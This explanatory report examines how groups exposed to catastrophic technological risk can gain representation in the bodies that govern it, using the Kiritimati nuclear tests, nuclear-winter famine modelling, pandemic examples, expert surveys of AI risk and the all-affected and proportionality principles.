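# Representing the groups most exposed to catastrophic technological risk in the institutions that govern it

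## What it means to represent people exposed to catastrophic risk

Some technologies can cause death or loss on the scale of a whole country, through use, misuse or accident. Governments and companies decide how to handle that risk, usually without the people it threatens most. Representing exposed groups means giving those people, or someone who answers to them, a recognised part in the decisions. People designing this representation can learn from decades of practice in nuclear, environmental and health governance, and from some clear failures. One of the clearest was on Kiritimati, a coral atoll in the central Pacific.

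### Kiritimati, 1957–62

Kiritimati, then called Christmas Island, belonged to Britain's Gilbert and Ellice Islands Colony and is now part of the Republic of Kiribati. Britain and the United States carried out 33 atmospheric nuclear tests in the area between 1957 and 1962. *Addressing the Humanitarian and Environmental Consequences of Atmospheric Nuclear Weapon Tests* (Alexis-Martin, Bolton and colleagues, 2021) places the first three over Malden, an uninhabited island 636 km from Kiritimati. The other 30 took place at Kiritimati or close to it, so the United Nations' *Report of the Co-Chairs of the informal working group on victim assistance* (2025) is slightly wrong to assign all 33 to Kiritimati. The Diplomat's *Our Nuclear Childhood* (2024), a profile of two sisters who grew up on Kiritimati during the tests, also gives the figure as 30.

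Islanders and servicemen bore the risk. When the British tests began, 258 i-Kiribati civilians lived on the island and worked for a copra plantation or the military; by the end of the programme there were almost 500. The British moved them to other islands or onto ships offshore for the early tests, but not for the last tests of 1958. According to US records, about 175 islanders were aboard a ship for each American test in 1962, but members of the survivors' association say that most people stayed on land. The UN report, which Kazakhstan and Kiribati drafted, describes "little protection and inadequate warning" and says that most residents lifted their tarpaulins because nobody had explained the danger. Teeua Tetua, a child at the time, remembered blankets and some eye protection, but "not enough glasses for everyone".

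How much illness followed is still disputed. Britain's Ministry of Defence maintains that almost all its servicemen received little or no additional radiation. Survivors report cancers, blindness and reproductive problems, but there has been very little research on the islanders' health, and Makurita Baaro, then Kiribati's ambassador, told the UN in 2015 that her country lacked the capacity to do it. Who should have had a say can be decided without that research, because the question arose before the first bomb fell.

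Britain's hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific began with a decision by a handful of people in London. *Grappling with the Bomb* (Maclellan, 2017) traces that decision to 16 June 1954, when the Defence Committee of Churchill's Cabinet secretly resolved to build the bomb. Parliament heard about the tests on 7 June 1956, twelve days before the first military team landed on Kiritimati. In 1957, with a moratorium on testing in prospect, officials moved the remaining tests from Malden to Kiritimati because "it would have taken too long to set up Malden again". Alexis-Martin and colleagues found that the local workers had no say in any of these decisions.

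Many people objected to the tests, but those with any access to decision-makers lived elsewhere. The political leaders of Western Samoa, which New Zealand administered under UN trusteeship, sent a five-page protest to New York, dated 25 May in the United Nations' *Petition from members of the council of State* (1956). According to the draft report in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Petitions Concerning the Trust Territory of Western Samoa* (1956), Britain's representative answered that the tests would take place "far from any inhabited islands". The Council, which supervised trust territories, rejected the petition by nine votes to one. Sixteen months later, Britain exploded a hydrogen bomb off the tip of an inhabited island. Customary leaders in the Cook Islands also asked for a more distant site. James Burns, whose Australian company owned plantations on two neighbouring islands, wrote directly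 to ministers, and Maclellan credits his letters with prompting officials to discuss how to look after the Gilbertese workers.

The residents of Kiritimati lived in a Crown colony, outside the trusteeship system, so they lacked even the Samoans' right to petition the Trusteeship Council. In 2006, 44 years after the last test, 300 survivors took a complaint to the European Parliament.

### The basic terms

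A *hazard* is the harmful event, such as a bomb exploding off the south-east tip of Kiritimati. *Exposure* means being in a place or position where a hazard would do harm. Families living in a village on Kiritimati were exposed, unlike the British Cabinet. *Vulnerability* is how badly a hazard would hurt a group, given its resources, health and ability to recover. A family with a clinic nearby and savings for a move is less vulnerable than a family with neither.

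Definitions of exposure vary. Hickey (2022), in *Climate Justice and Informal Representation*, follows the climate literature and treats exposure as one component of vulnerability, alongside sensitivity to harm and the capacity to adapt. Separating exposure from vulnerability helps designers because the two call for different remedies, such as moving a test site to reduce exposure or building a hospital to reduce vulnerability. Both have social causes. UNDRR, the UN's office for disaster risk reduction, lists poverty, weak building codes and population growth in hazardous areas among them.

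Officials can know that a group is vulnerable and still fail to protect it. In the 1950s, British planners assumed that "primitive peoples", without boots or regular washing, would absorb a larger dose than Europeans from the same fallout, yet the planners set a looser limit for them. A 1956 military report cited in the International Disarmament Institute's *Addressing Humanitarian and Environmental Harm from Nuclear Weapons* put the dosage for this category at about 15 times what the international radiation commission would permit.

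*Catastrophic technological risk* is the chance that a technology, through use, misuse or accident, causes death or loss on the scale of a country or larger. Nuclear war is the obvious example. The Kiritimati tests were well below that scale, though the weapons being tested could cause harm on that scale. The tests resemble the larger risks in that the people making the decisions were separate from the people in harm's way.

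*Affectedness* is how much a decision affects a group's interests, treated as a reason to give that group a say. The move from Malden to Kiritimati affected the plantation workers far more than it affected anyone who approved it. *Standing* is a recognised right to take part in a body or bring a claim before it, such as the Samoan leaders' right to petition.

*Representation* means speaking or acting in a decision on behalf of people who are not taking part in it. Kiribati's ambassador, Teburoro Tito, represented the people of Kiritimati at the UN in May 2026 when he asked states to recognise the role of affected communities (Mathieson, 2026, *Nuclear justice demanded at UN as Pacific nations recall devastating legacy*). *Authorisation* is the act by which a group makes someone its representative, as when the members of a survivors' association elect a president. *Accountability* is the group's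 ability to question, correct or replace that person, as when the same members vote the president out.

A representative can hold office without being authorized by the people concerned or accountable to them. In 1956, New Zealand's delegate, Sir Leslie Munro, spoke for Western Samoa at the Trusteeship Council. His government had appointed him and the trusteeship arrangement gave him his place, so Samoans could not remove him when he argued against their petition.

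An *affected persons' organisation* avoids some of this trouble, because the people who bear the harm run it. The Kiritimati Association of Cancer Patients Affected by the British and American Bomb Tests is one. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, by contrast, advocates for survivors among others.

Representation also happens outside institutions. Hickey calls this informal representation and includes in it protest, journalism, teaching and grassroots organising. Hickey objects that discussion of representation has focused on the "seat at the table", where there is room for only a few people, groups fall out over who gets in, and confidentiality keeps everyone else uninformed. The objection is fair, and Hickey wants informal work to supplement formal standing rather than replace it. Protests in Hiroshima show why both are needed. In March 1957 four people began a sit-in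 at the city's cenotaph against British nuclear tests, and thousands rallied there in April. The protests worried the British government, but it owed the protesters no reply and carried on with its tests.

### The forms of standing

Formal standing takes five forms, each giving more power than the last. The right to sue is separate from these because a court outside the deciding body grants the remedies.

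| Form of standing | What a holder can do | What a holder cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Being heard | Put facts and objections before the body | Make the body seek its views before deciding |
| Being consulted | Expect the body to ask for its views in time to use them | Make the body follow them |
| A seat without a vote | Attend, read the papers and speak in the debate | Count towards the result |
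| A vote | Count towards the result and bargain with other voters | Stop a decision alone, unless the rules require unanimity |
| The power to refuse | Stop a decision, or keep it from applying to the group | Dictate what happens instead |
| The right to sue (beside the five) | Ask a court to enforce the law or award compensation | Win because a decision was merely unwise, or reach a party outside the court's jurisdiction |

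The Samoan leaders were heard and received a courteous answer, which later events made out of date. A right to consultation would have required Britain to ask them before choosing a site, but Britain could still have gone ahead even if they objected.

A vote gives an exposed group less power than it appears to. How much power depends on the *blocking minority*, the smallest number of votes that can stop a decision. On a board of 20 that needs 14 votes to act, seven members can block a decision, so a group with one seat needs six allies. It may get nothing if the other members have already agreed among themselves. In the Trusteeship Council, the Samoans' only supporter was the Soviet Union, which had its own reasons for embarrassing Britain.

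The right to sue has a different weakness, which is that only states can bring cases against one another in the International Court of Justice (ICJ), and a state can often avoid a case by withholding its consent. Britain temporarily withdrew its acceptance of the court's compulsory jurisdiction because it feared that Japan would sue over the Kiritimati tests. It narrowed its acceptance again in 2017, this time on nuclear disarmament, after the Marshall Islands had brought a case. Still, New Zealand, which had helped Britain with its tests in the 1950s, went to the court in 1973 over French atmospheric testing, and its *Request for the indication of Interim Measures of Protection* relied in part on concern across the region about fallout. Islanders downwind could benefit from that case, although only a state could have brought it.

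The ranking measures only formal power. James Burns had no standing in any body that dealt with the tests, but officials responded more visibly to his letters than to the Cook Islands leaders' report. An assessment of an institution should therefore consider who gets a hearing informally as well as who holds a seat.

### How international bodies are usually built

In most intergovernmental bodies the members are states and only members vote, so everyone else has to take part indirectly. Many bodies give each state one vote, and some weight votes by money or population. Others work by consensus, which in practice lets a determined state hold up a decision.

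Observers may attend and often speak, usually after the states. Experts advise on facts, and the body chooses them for their knowledge rather than to represent a group. A *constituency* is a recognised group that shares one seat or speaking slot and chooses who fills it. At the UN climate talks, for example, youth organisations form one constituency and Indigenous peoples' organisations another. Constituencies make large numbers of participants manageable, but they force people with different interests to agree on one speaker.

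The committee that examined the Samoan petition shows the pattern most clearly. Its members were Belgium, Burma, China, France, the Soviet Union and the United States. Britain and New Zealand took part in the discussion as the governments concerned, while the Samoans were represented only by their five-page petition.

Institutions have become more open since then, but the distribution of votes has changed much less. Survivors now give presentations to a working group under the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), whose draft principles for a victims' trust fund say that affected communities "are expected to be consulted, as appropriate". Usually only states vote, but there are exceptions. The International Labour Organization has given workers' and employers' delegates their own votes alongside governments since 1919, and several health funds created since 2000 give seats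 to people living with the diseases they target.

### Why a state can be a poor proxy

Defenders of this structure usually argue that governments already represent their people, and they are partly right. States have diplomats, legal personality and access to meetings closed to survivors' associations, and Kiribati has used all three to keep the nuclear tests on the UN's agenda. But the argument fails in a few recurring situations, and exposed groups are often in several of them at once.

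The state that represents a group may also be creating the risk the group faces. Britain governed Kiritimati and tested nuclear bombs there, and New Zealand assisted those tests while representing Western Samoa, whose people opposed them. Hansard (1956) records an MP, Mr Brockway, raising the similar case of Bikini, where the United States had removed the islanders to test its own weapons. He called it "the last conceivable irony" that people under trusteeship should have to petition their trustee against its bombs.

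A government also weighs a small group's interests against those of everyone else it answers to. Britain told the Trusteeship Council that its defence required thermonuclear weapons, and the interests of a few hundred plantation workers who could not vote in British elections were never likely to outweigh that. Distance makes such groups easier to overlook. The colony's administrative capital, Tarawa, was nearly 3,300 km from the Line Islands, which include Kiritimati.

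A state may also prefer not to collect or share information. Alexis-Martin and colleagues quote a Royal Air Force memo expressing concern about taking airmen's blood samples, because a later case of leukaemia might make allegations about radiation "difficult to refute". Communities in the Pacific and Central Asia told the UN working group that the testing states still keep most of their medical studies classified.

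Independence removed the conflict of interest for Kiritimati but did not fully close the gap in representation. Kiribati is one of the world's least developed countries, and it must divide its attention between rising seas and the nuclear tests. It supported a survey of survivors' needs, which reached 20 people. Residents who spoke to Alexis-Martin for a project on the TPNW wanted "someone local who is part of the community to represent them", even though their former president was leading the work at the UN.

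Whoever designs representation for an exposed group has to find out who is exposed, decide what that exposure entitles them to, pick a form of standing, and decide how the group chooses its representative. The representative then needs money, information and time, and someone has to check later whether the representation changed any decisions. A person judging an existing institution goes through the same steps to find any that its founders skipped.

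## Working out who is most exposed

The British government could easily have listed everyone at risk on Kiritimati, because only a few hundred civilians lived there. It is harder to identify who is most exposed to a nuclear war, a pandemic or an AI catastrophe, because these would reach people through long chains of cause and effect, often in countries that had no part in starting them. Anyone designing representation has to trace those chains before deciding which groups are unrepresented.

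### The procedure

The first step is to define the hazard narrowly enough to trace. "Nuclear weapons" is too broad because it covers a test, an accident at a base and a war between superpowers, each of which would hurt different people. The next step is to trace the routes by which the hazard reaches people, such as blast, hunger or the collapse of a hospital system. The places affected differ by route, and the longest route may harm the most people. Analysts can then estimate the share of each group along those routes that would die or suffer serious loss. The last step is to choose a measure, usually total deaths, risk per person or ability to recover. The ranking of groups can change depending on which measure is used.

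Expected deaths in a group equal the chance that the hazard occurs, multiplied by the size of the group, multiplied by the share of the group that would die. If the hazard could take several forms, the total is the sum of the expected deaths from each form.

The following example is invented. Country R builds a powerful technology. Countries P and Q do not, but a disaster would reach them too.

| Country | Population | Share killed if disaster strikes | Deaths | Share of all deaths | Survivors |
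|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 million | 40% | 400 million | 91% | 600 million |
| Q | 10 million | 80% | 8 million | 2% | 2 million |
| R (builds the technology) | 300 million | 10% | 30 million | 7% | 270 million |

These are the expected deaths if a disaster happens. If the chance of a disaster is one in a hundred each year, the expected deaths per year are a hundredth as large (4 million, 80,000 and 300,000), and the ranking stays the same.

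P has the most deaths, but Q loses the largest share of its population. Someone living in Q is twice as likely to die as someone in P, and eight times as likely as someone in R. Which country would find it hardest to recover depends on things the table doesn't show, such as food stocks, savings, hospitals, and whether any neighbour could help. Q looks worst placed, since 2 million survivors would have to run a country built for 10 million, but if Q could feed itself and P could not, the order might change within a year.

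R decides how the risk is run, and its citizens each face the least danger. A disaster would still kill 30 million of them, three times Q's whole population, so they are an exposed group as well as the public of the country causing the danger. R's national average can also hide groups at much higher risk. Suppose 2.5 million of its citizens live around the plants where the technology is made, and a disaster would kill 80% of them. They face the same risk as the people of Q, even though R's average is still 10%.

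The right measure depends on the question. Deciding where to store emergency food requires totals, while working out which nations might cease to exist requires risk per person. The choice is also political, because P's diplomats will argue for totals and Q's for risk per person. A designer who publishes all three figures and explains why they rely on one is harder to accuse of choosing it to favour one country.

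### Nuclear war

The blast, fire and radiation of a nuclear war kill people in and around the targets, but the smoke can also kill people on other continents. Bombs dropped on cities and industrial areas start firestorms, which send soot into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight heats the soot, which makes it rise further, and winds spread it around the world, where it blocks sunlight for years. The land cools, rainfall drops, and crops ripen late or fail. Countries that are short of food stop exporting it, which leads to famine in countries that were not attacked.

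A 2022 study traced this chain country by country for six simulated nuclear wars, linking a climate model to models of crops and fisheries. In the smallest war, India and Pakistan use 100 warheads of 15 kilotons each, putting 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. In the largest, the United States, its allies and Russia use 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each, producing 150 million tonnes. Cooling over cropland peaks at about 1.5°C in the smallest war and nearly 15°C in the largest. For comparison, the world was about 5°C cooler than now during the last ice age. Calories from crops worldwide fall by 7% over the first five years after the smallest war, and by about 90% in the third and fourth years after the largest.

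Famine would cause most of the deaths. The largest war modelled would kill 360 million people directly and leave 5.3 billion without food by the end of the second year. A war between India and Pakistan with 500 warheads would kill 164 million directly and leave 2.5 billion without food.

The table gives the change in food calories available in selected countries in the second year, compared with 2010. It assumes that international trade in food has stopped and that people eat half the grain they now feed to livestock.

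| Country | Small India–Pakistan war | Large India–Pakistan war | US–Russia war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | +25% | −89% | −99% |
| United States | +71% | −79% | −99% |
| China | −2% | −82% | −99.6% |
| North Korea | −13% | −99.5% | −99.9% |
| United Kingdom | +31% | −72% | −94% |
| France | +59% | +11% | −99% |
| India | −1% | −18% | −65% |
| Pakistan | −1% | −16% | −84% |
| World | +14% | −37% | −77% |

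India and Pakistan lose less than a fifth of their food in their own large war, while Russia, China and the United States lose around four-fifths or more. The difference is due to latitude, because cooling does most damage where the growing season is already short. The figures cover only the effects of soot and leave out ruined roads, contaminated land and broken supply chains in the countries at war. Even so, a designer who counted only the countries at war as exposed would miss most of the people who starve.

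The results depend heavily on the assumption about trade. In the small war, the world has more food for people than in 2010, because they eat grain that once went to animals, yet 255 million go without because countries do not trade food. By the same modelling, ending the food trade with no war at all would leave about 5% of people, or some 350 million, whom their own countries could not feed. The most exposed people in the small war are therefore those who depend on imports, and the modellers single out African and Middle Eastern countries as severely affected. If countries instead shared food equally, wasted none at home and gave all livestock grain to people, there would be enough for everyone even after the large India–Pakistan war.

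How the model treats food stocks matters less after the first year. The modellers assumed that people would eat all stored food in that year, though rationing could make it last longer, and their country figures describe the food available in the second. They also left out greenhouses, cold-tolerant crops and foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms and some proteins grown from gas, any of which could save lives if farmers and factories switched in time. Other assumptions behind the death figures are generous, including that each country would share its food to keep as many people alive as possible, which few governments would manage in a famine.

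Scientists also disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would produce and spread. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the ways humanity might die out, cites these estimates alongside work by Reisner and colleagues, who predict much less. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* traces the uncertainty to how many cities are hit, how much smoke each fire gives off, what share reaches the upper atmosphere and how long the effects last. The dispute affects where the victims would live as well as how many there would be. Almost every country has a stake if the 2022 modelling is right, but if Reisner and colleagues are right, a larger share of the victims would live in the target countries, which would weaken the case for seating distant countries as famine victims. A designer should therefore keep two lists of exposed groups, one for each result, and be most confident about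 the groups on both.

The United Nations has set up a scientific panel that may narrow the gap. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to select members for their scientific expertise, with a balance of regions and of men and women. According to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the panel has 21 members and must examine how nuclear war would affect climate, farming, health and economies at local, regional and planetary scale. It is due to report in 2027. The last comparable UN study dates from 1988.

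France, Russia and the United Kingdom, all nuclear-armed, were the only states to vote against the panel in committee, while 144 voted in favour (Reaching Critical Will, *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, 2024). China voted for it, and most of the other nuclear-armed states abstained. On the 2022 figures, Russia and Britain would lose most of their food in a war between two other countries, so their citizens have good reason to want the research.

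The panel must also take evidence from affected communities, which gives them a right to be heard, as the previous section defines it. Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025) reports that at its first meeting, in September 2025, the panel chose as co-deputy chair Masao Tomonaga, a doctor from Nagasaki who survived the atomic bombing. He serves as a scientist, however, and no survivors' association appointed him. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes the panel's consultation with governments, scientists and civil society groups in New York in April 2026, and UNODA's *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (2026) lists a session in Geneva for 15 September.

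### Pandemics

A new pathogen that spreads easily through the air can eventually reach almost anyone, so exposure differs less between groups than it does in a nuclear war. Groups still differ in how early they are exposed, whether they get treatment, and whether they get a vaccine before infection. Nurses and doctors are among the first exposed, often before anyone has identified the pathogen. If it came from a laboratory accident, the laboratory's staff and neighbours are also among the first.

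The group with the highest risk per person can account for a small share of expected deaths. In a hypothetical case, 100,000 people live near a laboratory. Each year there is a 0.9% chance of a leak that stays in the neighbourhood and a 0.1% chance of one that becomes a pandemic. Either would kill 1% of the people it reached. The neighbours are exposed to both, so each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from a leak in a given year. Everyone else on Earth is exposed only to the pandemic and has a 1 in 100,000 chance. The neighbours bear ten times the risk per person but account for about 10 expected deaths a year, compared with some 80,000 in the rest of a world of 8 billion.

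A planning inquiry would hear from the laboratory's neighbours, who live close enough to attend. The other 8 billion people have no similar chance to object, although nearly all the expected deaths would be among them. Both groups have a claim to be heard, but a body that licenses the laboratory could easily satisfy the neighbours and forget everyone else.

Vaccine timing also affects who is most exposed. COVID-19 vaccines reached most rich countries months before they reached many poor ones. Suppose a pathogen infects 2.5% of the population of each of the imaginary countries P and R every month until a vaccine arrives and stops it. R gets the vaccine after 12 months and has good hospitals, so 1% of those infected die. P gets it after 24 months, and 2% of those infected die.

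R would suffer 900,000 deaths and P 12 million. A person in P would be four times as likely to die, because the longer wait for a vaccine doubles the risk and weaker hospitals double it again. If the vaccine reached both countries after 12 months, 6 million fewer people in P would die. P's people therefore have as much at stake in the body that allocates vaccines as in any body that prevents outbreaks. A designer who traced the hazard only as far as the first infection would overlook the need to represent them in vaccine allocation.

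### AI: the people who use it and the people it affects

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so estimates of who would suffer in one rest on judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 kinds of risk, from fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see each other's ratings and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts finished all of them.

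For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as now, and then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

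On the first assumption, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for cyberattacks and weapons. With precautions, both estimates fell to 12%, but five risks stayed above 10% and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

These figures measure expert concern and should not be read as forecasts. Many of the experts volunteered, they rated only their own fields, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 800 million people by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but that is a far worse event than the one the experts rated. The threshold also counts both a $100 billion fraud with no deaths and an engineered plague as catastrophic, though the groups exposed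 to them would hardly overlap.

The results on vulnerability are more useful to a designer. The experts rated the vulnerability of seven roles on a scale from 1 to 5, considering both exposure to a risk and how badly it would hurt. AI users scored 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, and so did "affected stakeholders", people whom AI decisions affect even if they never use the technology. Developers scored 3 or 4. The companies that supply computing power and data scored 2 on most risks.

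The experts' ratings of responsibility were largely the reverse. They gave 4 or 5 to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, but only 2 or 3 to affected stakeholders. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". R and P are related in much the same way in the invented example. Saeri and colleagues note that the same split exists in aviation and medicine, where mandatory standards, inspection and liability oblige the responsible parties to protect everyone else. They found such mechanisms for AI "nascent or absent".

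The experts agreed most at the extremes of the scale. They reached consensus on 81% of the pairings of role and risk that they rated "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those rated "moderately vulnerable". The finding that users and the public are highly vulnerable is therefore fairly reliable, at least as a summary of expert opinion.

The study's categories are still too coarse for allocating seats. "Affected stakeholders" includes nearly everyone alive, and the study rated roles and industries, not countries, so a Kenyan content moderator and a Swiss pensioner get the same score. One of the study's own experts objected to the categories, noting that a bank using a biased system is highly vulnerable but "the person who doesn't get a loan" is extremely so. Anyone using these ratings has to divide the public further by income, occupation, place and legal protection to work out who needs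 representing.

Another difficulty is that Saeri and colleagues defined exposure by how far a group's people, operations and assets interact with AI systems or depend on them. This definition works for a bank facing fraud but works poorly for an engineered pandemic, which could kill someone who has never used a computer. The experts gave low ratings to the sector that contains agriculture, partly because it uses less AI, so those ratings are not evidence that farmers are safe from a catastrophe that causes mass death.

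Of the 211 experts on the panel whose region is known, 167 came from North America or Europe, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. The panel could hardly have identified dangers specific to African countries, so evidence of those countries' exposure needs to come from other sources.

### AI: the Global South

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) argues that the poorer countries of the Global South face greater danger from advanced AI even though they build little of it. The paper defines advanced AI as systems that match or surpass people at most economically valuable mental work, and the Global South as more than 130 countries, excluding China and Singapore. It argues that these countries' existing weaknesses will make a general hazard worse for them in six ways.

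Trade can spread economic harm. Many of these countries rely on income from cheap labour, including call centres and IT services for foreign firms. If AI does that work for less, the firms can bring it home, and robots could later have the same effect on factory work. A town could lose its main employer to AI without ever having bought an AI system. The Delphi study's definition would tend to undercount people who are exposed to AI without using it.

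Of the routes to harm, war comes closest to what this report means by catastrophe. Africa had around 31 armed conflicts involving states in 2020, and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017. Autonomous weapons could make such wars easier to start and more lethal, and AI might help a group design a biological weapon. Sceptics reply that armies and rebels in poor countries will lack the expertise and computing power to use such systems. Abungu and colleagues answer that foreign backers could supply them, as outside powers have reportedly sent drones to both sides in Sudan, and that prices will probably fall. That seems right for drones, which have already spread this way, but less certain for the most advanced systems, whose makers have reasons to restrict access.

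A government can use AI to watch its critics anywhere, but citizens are less able to stop it where the courts are corrupt, data protection laws are missing and independent groups are short of money. According to the paper, people in poorer countries also trust AI more and have had less schooling, which could make them easier to manipulate. Adult literacy in sub-Saharan Africa was 66% in 2020, compared with 89% worldwide. The paper also warns that systems trained mostly on Western material will carry Western norms into other cultures.

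The evidence is weakest on manipulation. One of the surveys behind the claim about trust found more trust in Brazil, China, India and South Africa than in Global North countries, but the paper's definition of the Global South excludes China. The link from schooling to manipulation comes from studies of who believes false information, a related but different problem. Better-educated users who rely on AI all day might be just as easy to manipulate.

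The sixth route is mass death caused by AI systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. The paper gives reasons to fear this outcome but none for thinking that poorer countries would fare worse than rich ones. It says such deaths would be "particularly unjust" in poorer countries because the technology is developed elsewhere and mainly benefits others. This claim is about fairness and could be true even if everyone faced the same risk. Separating it from the claims about exposure makes both easier to defend.

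The paper makes a good case that similar AI systems would do more economic and political damage where institutions are weak. Its case about catastrophe is strong for war but unproven for other kinds. The categories are also broad. "The Global South" covers more than 130 countries, some with large technology industries and some with little electricity, so a single seat for it would represent groups that face different risks.

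### Are the poor always most exposed?

Poverty usually makes harm worse. People with savings can move, buy food at famine prices or pay for treatment. In 2020, between 720 million and 811 million people were undernourished even though the world grew more than enough food, and there is little reason to expect food to be shared more fairly after a disaster. The pattern also holds for climate change. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), an annual review by the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation, finds that heatwaves, droughts and floods are already doing the most harm to the people who did least to cause them.

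But poverty mainly affects vulnerability, and exposure often depends on other factors. In a US–Russia war, the people at greatest direct risk live in some of the world's richest cities. In a large war between India and Pakistan, the United States would lose a far greater share of its food than India would. Both results depend heavily on latitude and the list of targets, and little on income.

Wealth can still protect a country from some versions of the same hazard. If the United States diverted half of its livestock grain to people, its food loss after the large India–Pakistan war would fall only from 86% to 79%. After a medium-sized war between the same countries, the diversion would almost eliminate a 46% loss. A country that feeds much of its grain to animals has a reserve that a country of subsistence farmers lacks, but the reserve runs out if the harvest fails badly enough.

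Remote islands may do better than either. In the 2022 modelling, Australia keeps more food per person than other nations after the largest war, and New Zealand also suffers less than most. Australia's result depends heavily on wheat, which supplies almost half its calories once trade ends, and on how the model handles that crop. Both countries would probably have to take in refugees. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* tests New Zealand's food supply against a worst case in which all trade ends, even with Australia.

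Remoteness has also put islands at risk. Officials chose Kiritimati, in the central Pacific, for hydrogen bomb tests because it was far from their own cities. The same remoteness might spare an island the worst of a nuclear winter, although an island that imports most of its food would gain little from it. A group can therefore be called exposed or safe only in relation to a specific hazard.

Human extinction would remove the differences in exposure between living groups. Everyone would die, no group would recover, and each group's death toll would equal its population. *Extinction of the human species* judges a nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly, so this equality applies to a small set of scenarios. In those scenarios, poor countries can no longer claim that they would suffer more per person, but they can still object that others are risking their lives without their consent.

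People not yet born are the largest group that stands to lose from a catastrophe. Their number depends on how long humanity would last without one, which nobody can estimate with confidence, but on most assumptions they far outnumber the living. They cannot run an affected persons' organisation or vote a representative out, so living people have to speak for them. Abungu and colleagues note that many communities in the Global South have traditions of care for future generations.

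## Deciding what exposure entitles a group to

Even after the exposed groups are identified, it remains to decide whether they are owed a warning, protection, compensation afterwards, or a say in the decision that endangers them. A say is the hardest of these to secure, because it takes power from people who already have it. Political philosophers have two main theories about who should have a say.

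### People a decision affects and people it binds

Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Roman law had a similar maxim, and the political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its modern form in 1970. According to *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024), Dahl thought it was very likely the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but he almost immediately saw a problem with it. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

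The *all-subjected principle* gives a say to the people a government can command. Its defenders reason that the power to coerce people must be justifiable to those people in particular. The philosopher Nancy Fraser extends the principle to everyone subject to the same structure of governance, which may be international.

The tests at Kiritimati show how the principles differ. The plantation workers lived under British colonial rule, so either principle would have given them a say. The Samoan leaders who petitioned the UN lived under New Zealand's administration, where Britain had no authority, so only the all-affected principle supports their claim. Most people exposed to a catastrophe are in the Samoans' position. For example, a family that would starve after a war between India and Pakistan may live under neither country's laws.

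Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, defends the all-affected principle with the example of a fishing quota, which binds only a government's own fishermen but affects foreign fishermen too. Goodin thinks national electorates made sense mainly because people who live close together tend to affect one another. In a later chapter in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), he adds that the all-subjected principle would also let many foreigners vote, because states apply some of their criminal laws abroad, for instance to counterfeiters and terrorists. Votes granted on that basis would do little for exposed groups, since a farmer in Kenya might gain a say over American counterfeiting law and still have none over American nuclear weapons.

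### Can anyone say in advance who is affected?

Goodin found a serious problem in the principle he was defending. If only the people a decision actually affects may vote, nobody can draw up the list of voters until the vote is over. For example, when a committee decides whether to license a laboratory that will handle dangerous pathogens, the neighbours face a new risk, and so should have had a vote, only if the committee grants the licence.

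Goodin would include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect, compared with the status quo. But the possible outcomes depend on the agenda, and almost anything could go on it. He accepts that the ideal would therefore give "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Since that is impossible, he falls back on international law, under which people could claim compensation for harm from other countries' decisions.

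Critics object that a principle that includes everyone cannot define an electorate, which was its original purpose. This objection is strong if the aim is to decide who belongs to a state, but it matters less for a body with a fixed task, because the task limits what the body can decide. A laboratory regulator, for example, makes decisions only about laboratories, so its designer can trace how a leak would reach people and draw up a usable list of those its decisions could harm.

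That reply only partly succeeds, because a designer can trace only the routes to catastrophe that somebody has thought of. Scientists first described nuclear winter in the early 1980s, so a list of exposed groups from the 1960s would have missed most of the people who might starve. For AI, the routes are still largely guesswork. An institution therefore needs a way for groups to apply for recognition after it is set up.

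Groups exposed to catastrophic risk need influence before a decision is made, because compensation afterward is a poor substitute. The dead cannot collect it, and survivors might not be able to either. If a disaster killed 30 million people in the hypothetical Country R, R might have no government able to pay the survivors in P and Q.

Fung and Gray describe a more modest use of the all-affected principle, as an alarm. If a decision damages someone's important interests and that person has no influence over it, something may be wrong and somebody should investigate. People can judge an existing institution this way without settling who would vote on what in an ideal world.

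### Influence in proportion to the stake

When a decision affects very many people, it matters whether they should all count equally. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think they should not. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), they propose that power over a decision "should be proportional to individual stakes", and they apply this to decisions ranging from scratching one's nose to pushing the nuclear button. A person's stake is how differently the available options would affect their interests, understood as human flourishing. Feeling strongly about an issue does not by itself increase a person's stake.

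On this view, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they usually are among citizens in a national election. People with no stake get no vote. If only one person has a stake in a decision, such as where she lives or what she believes, she decides alone.

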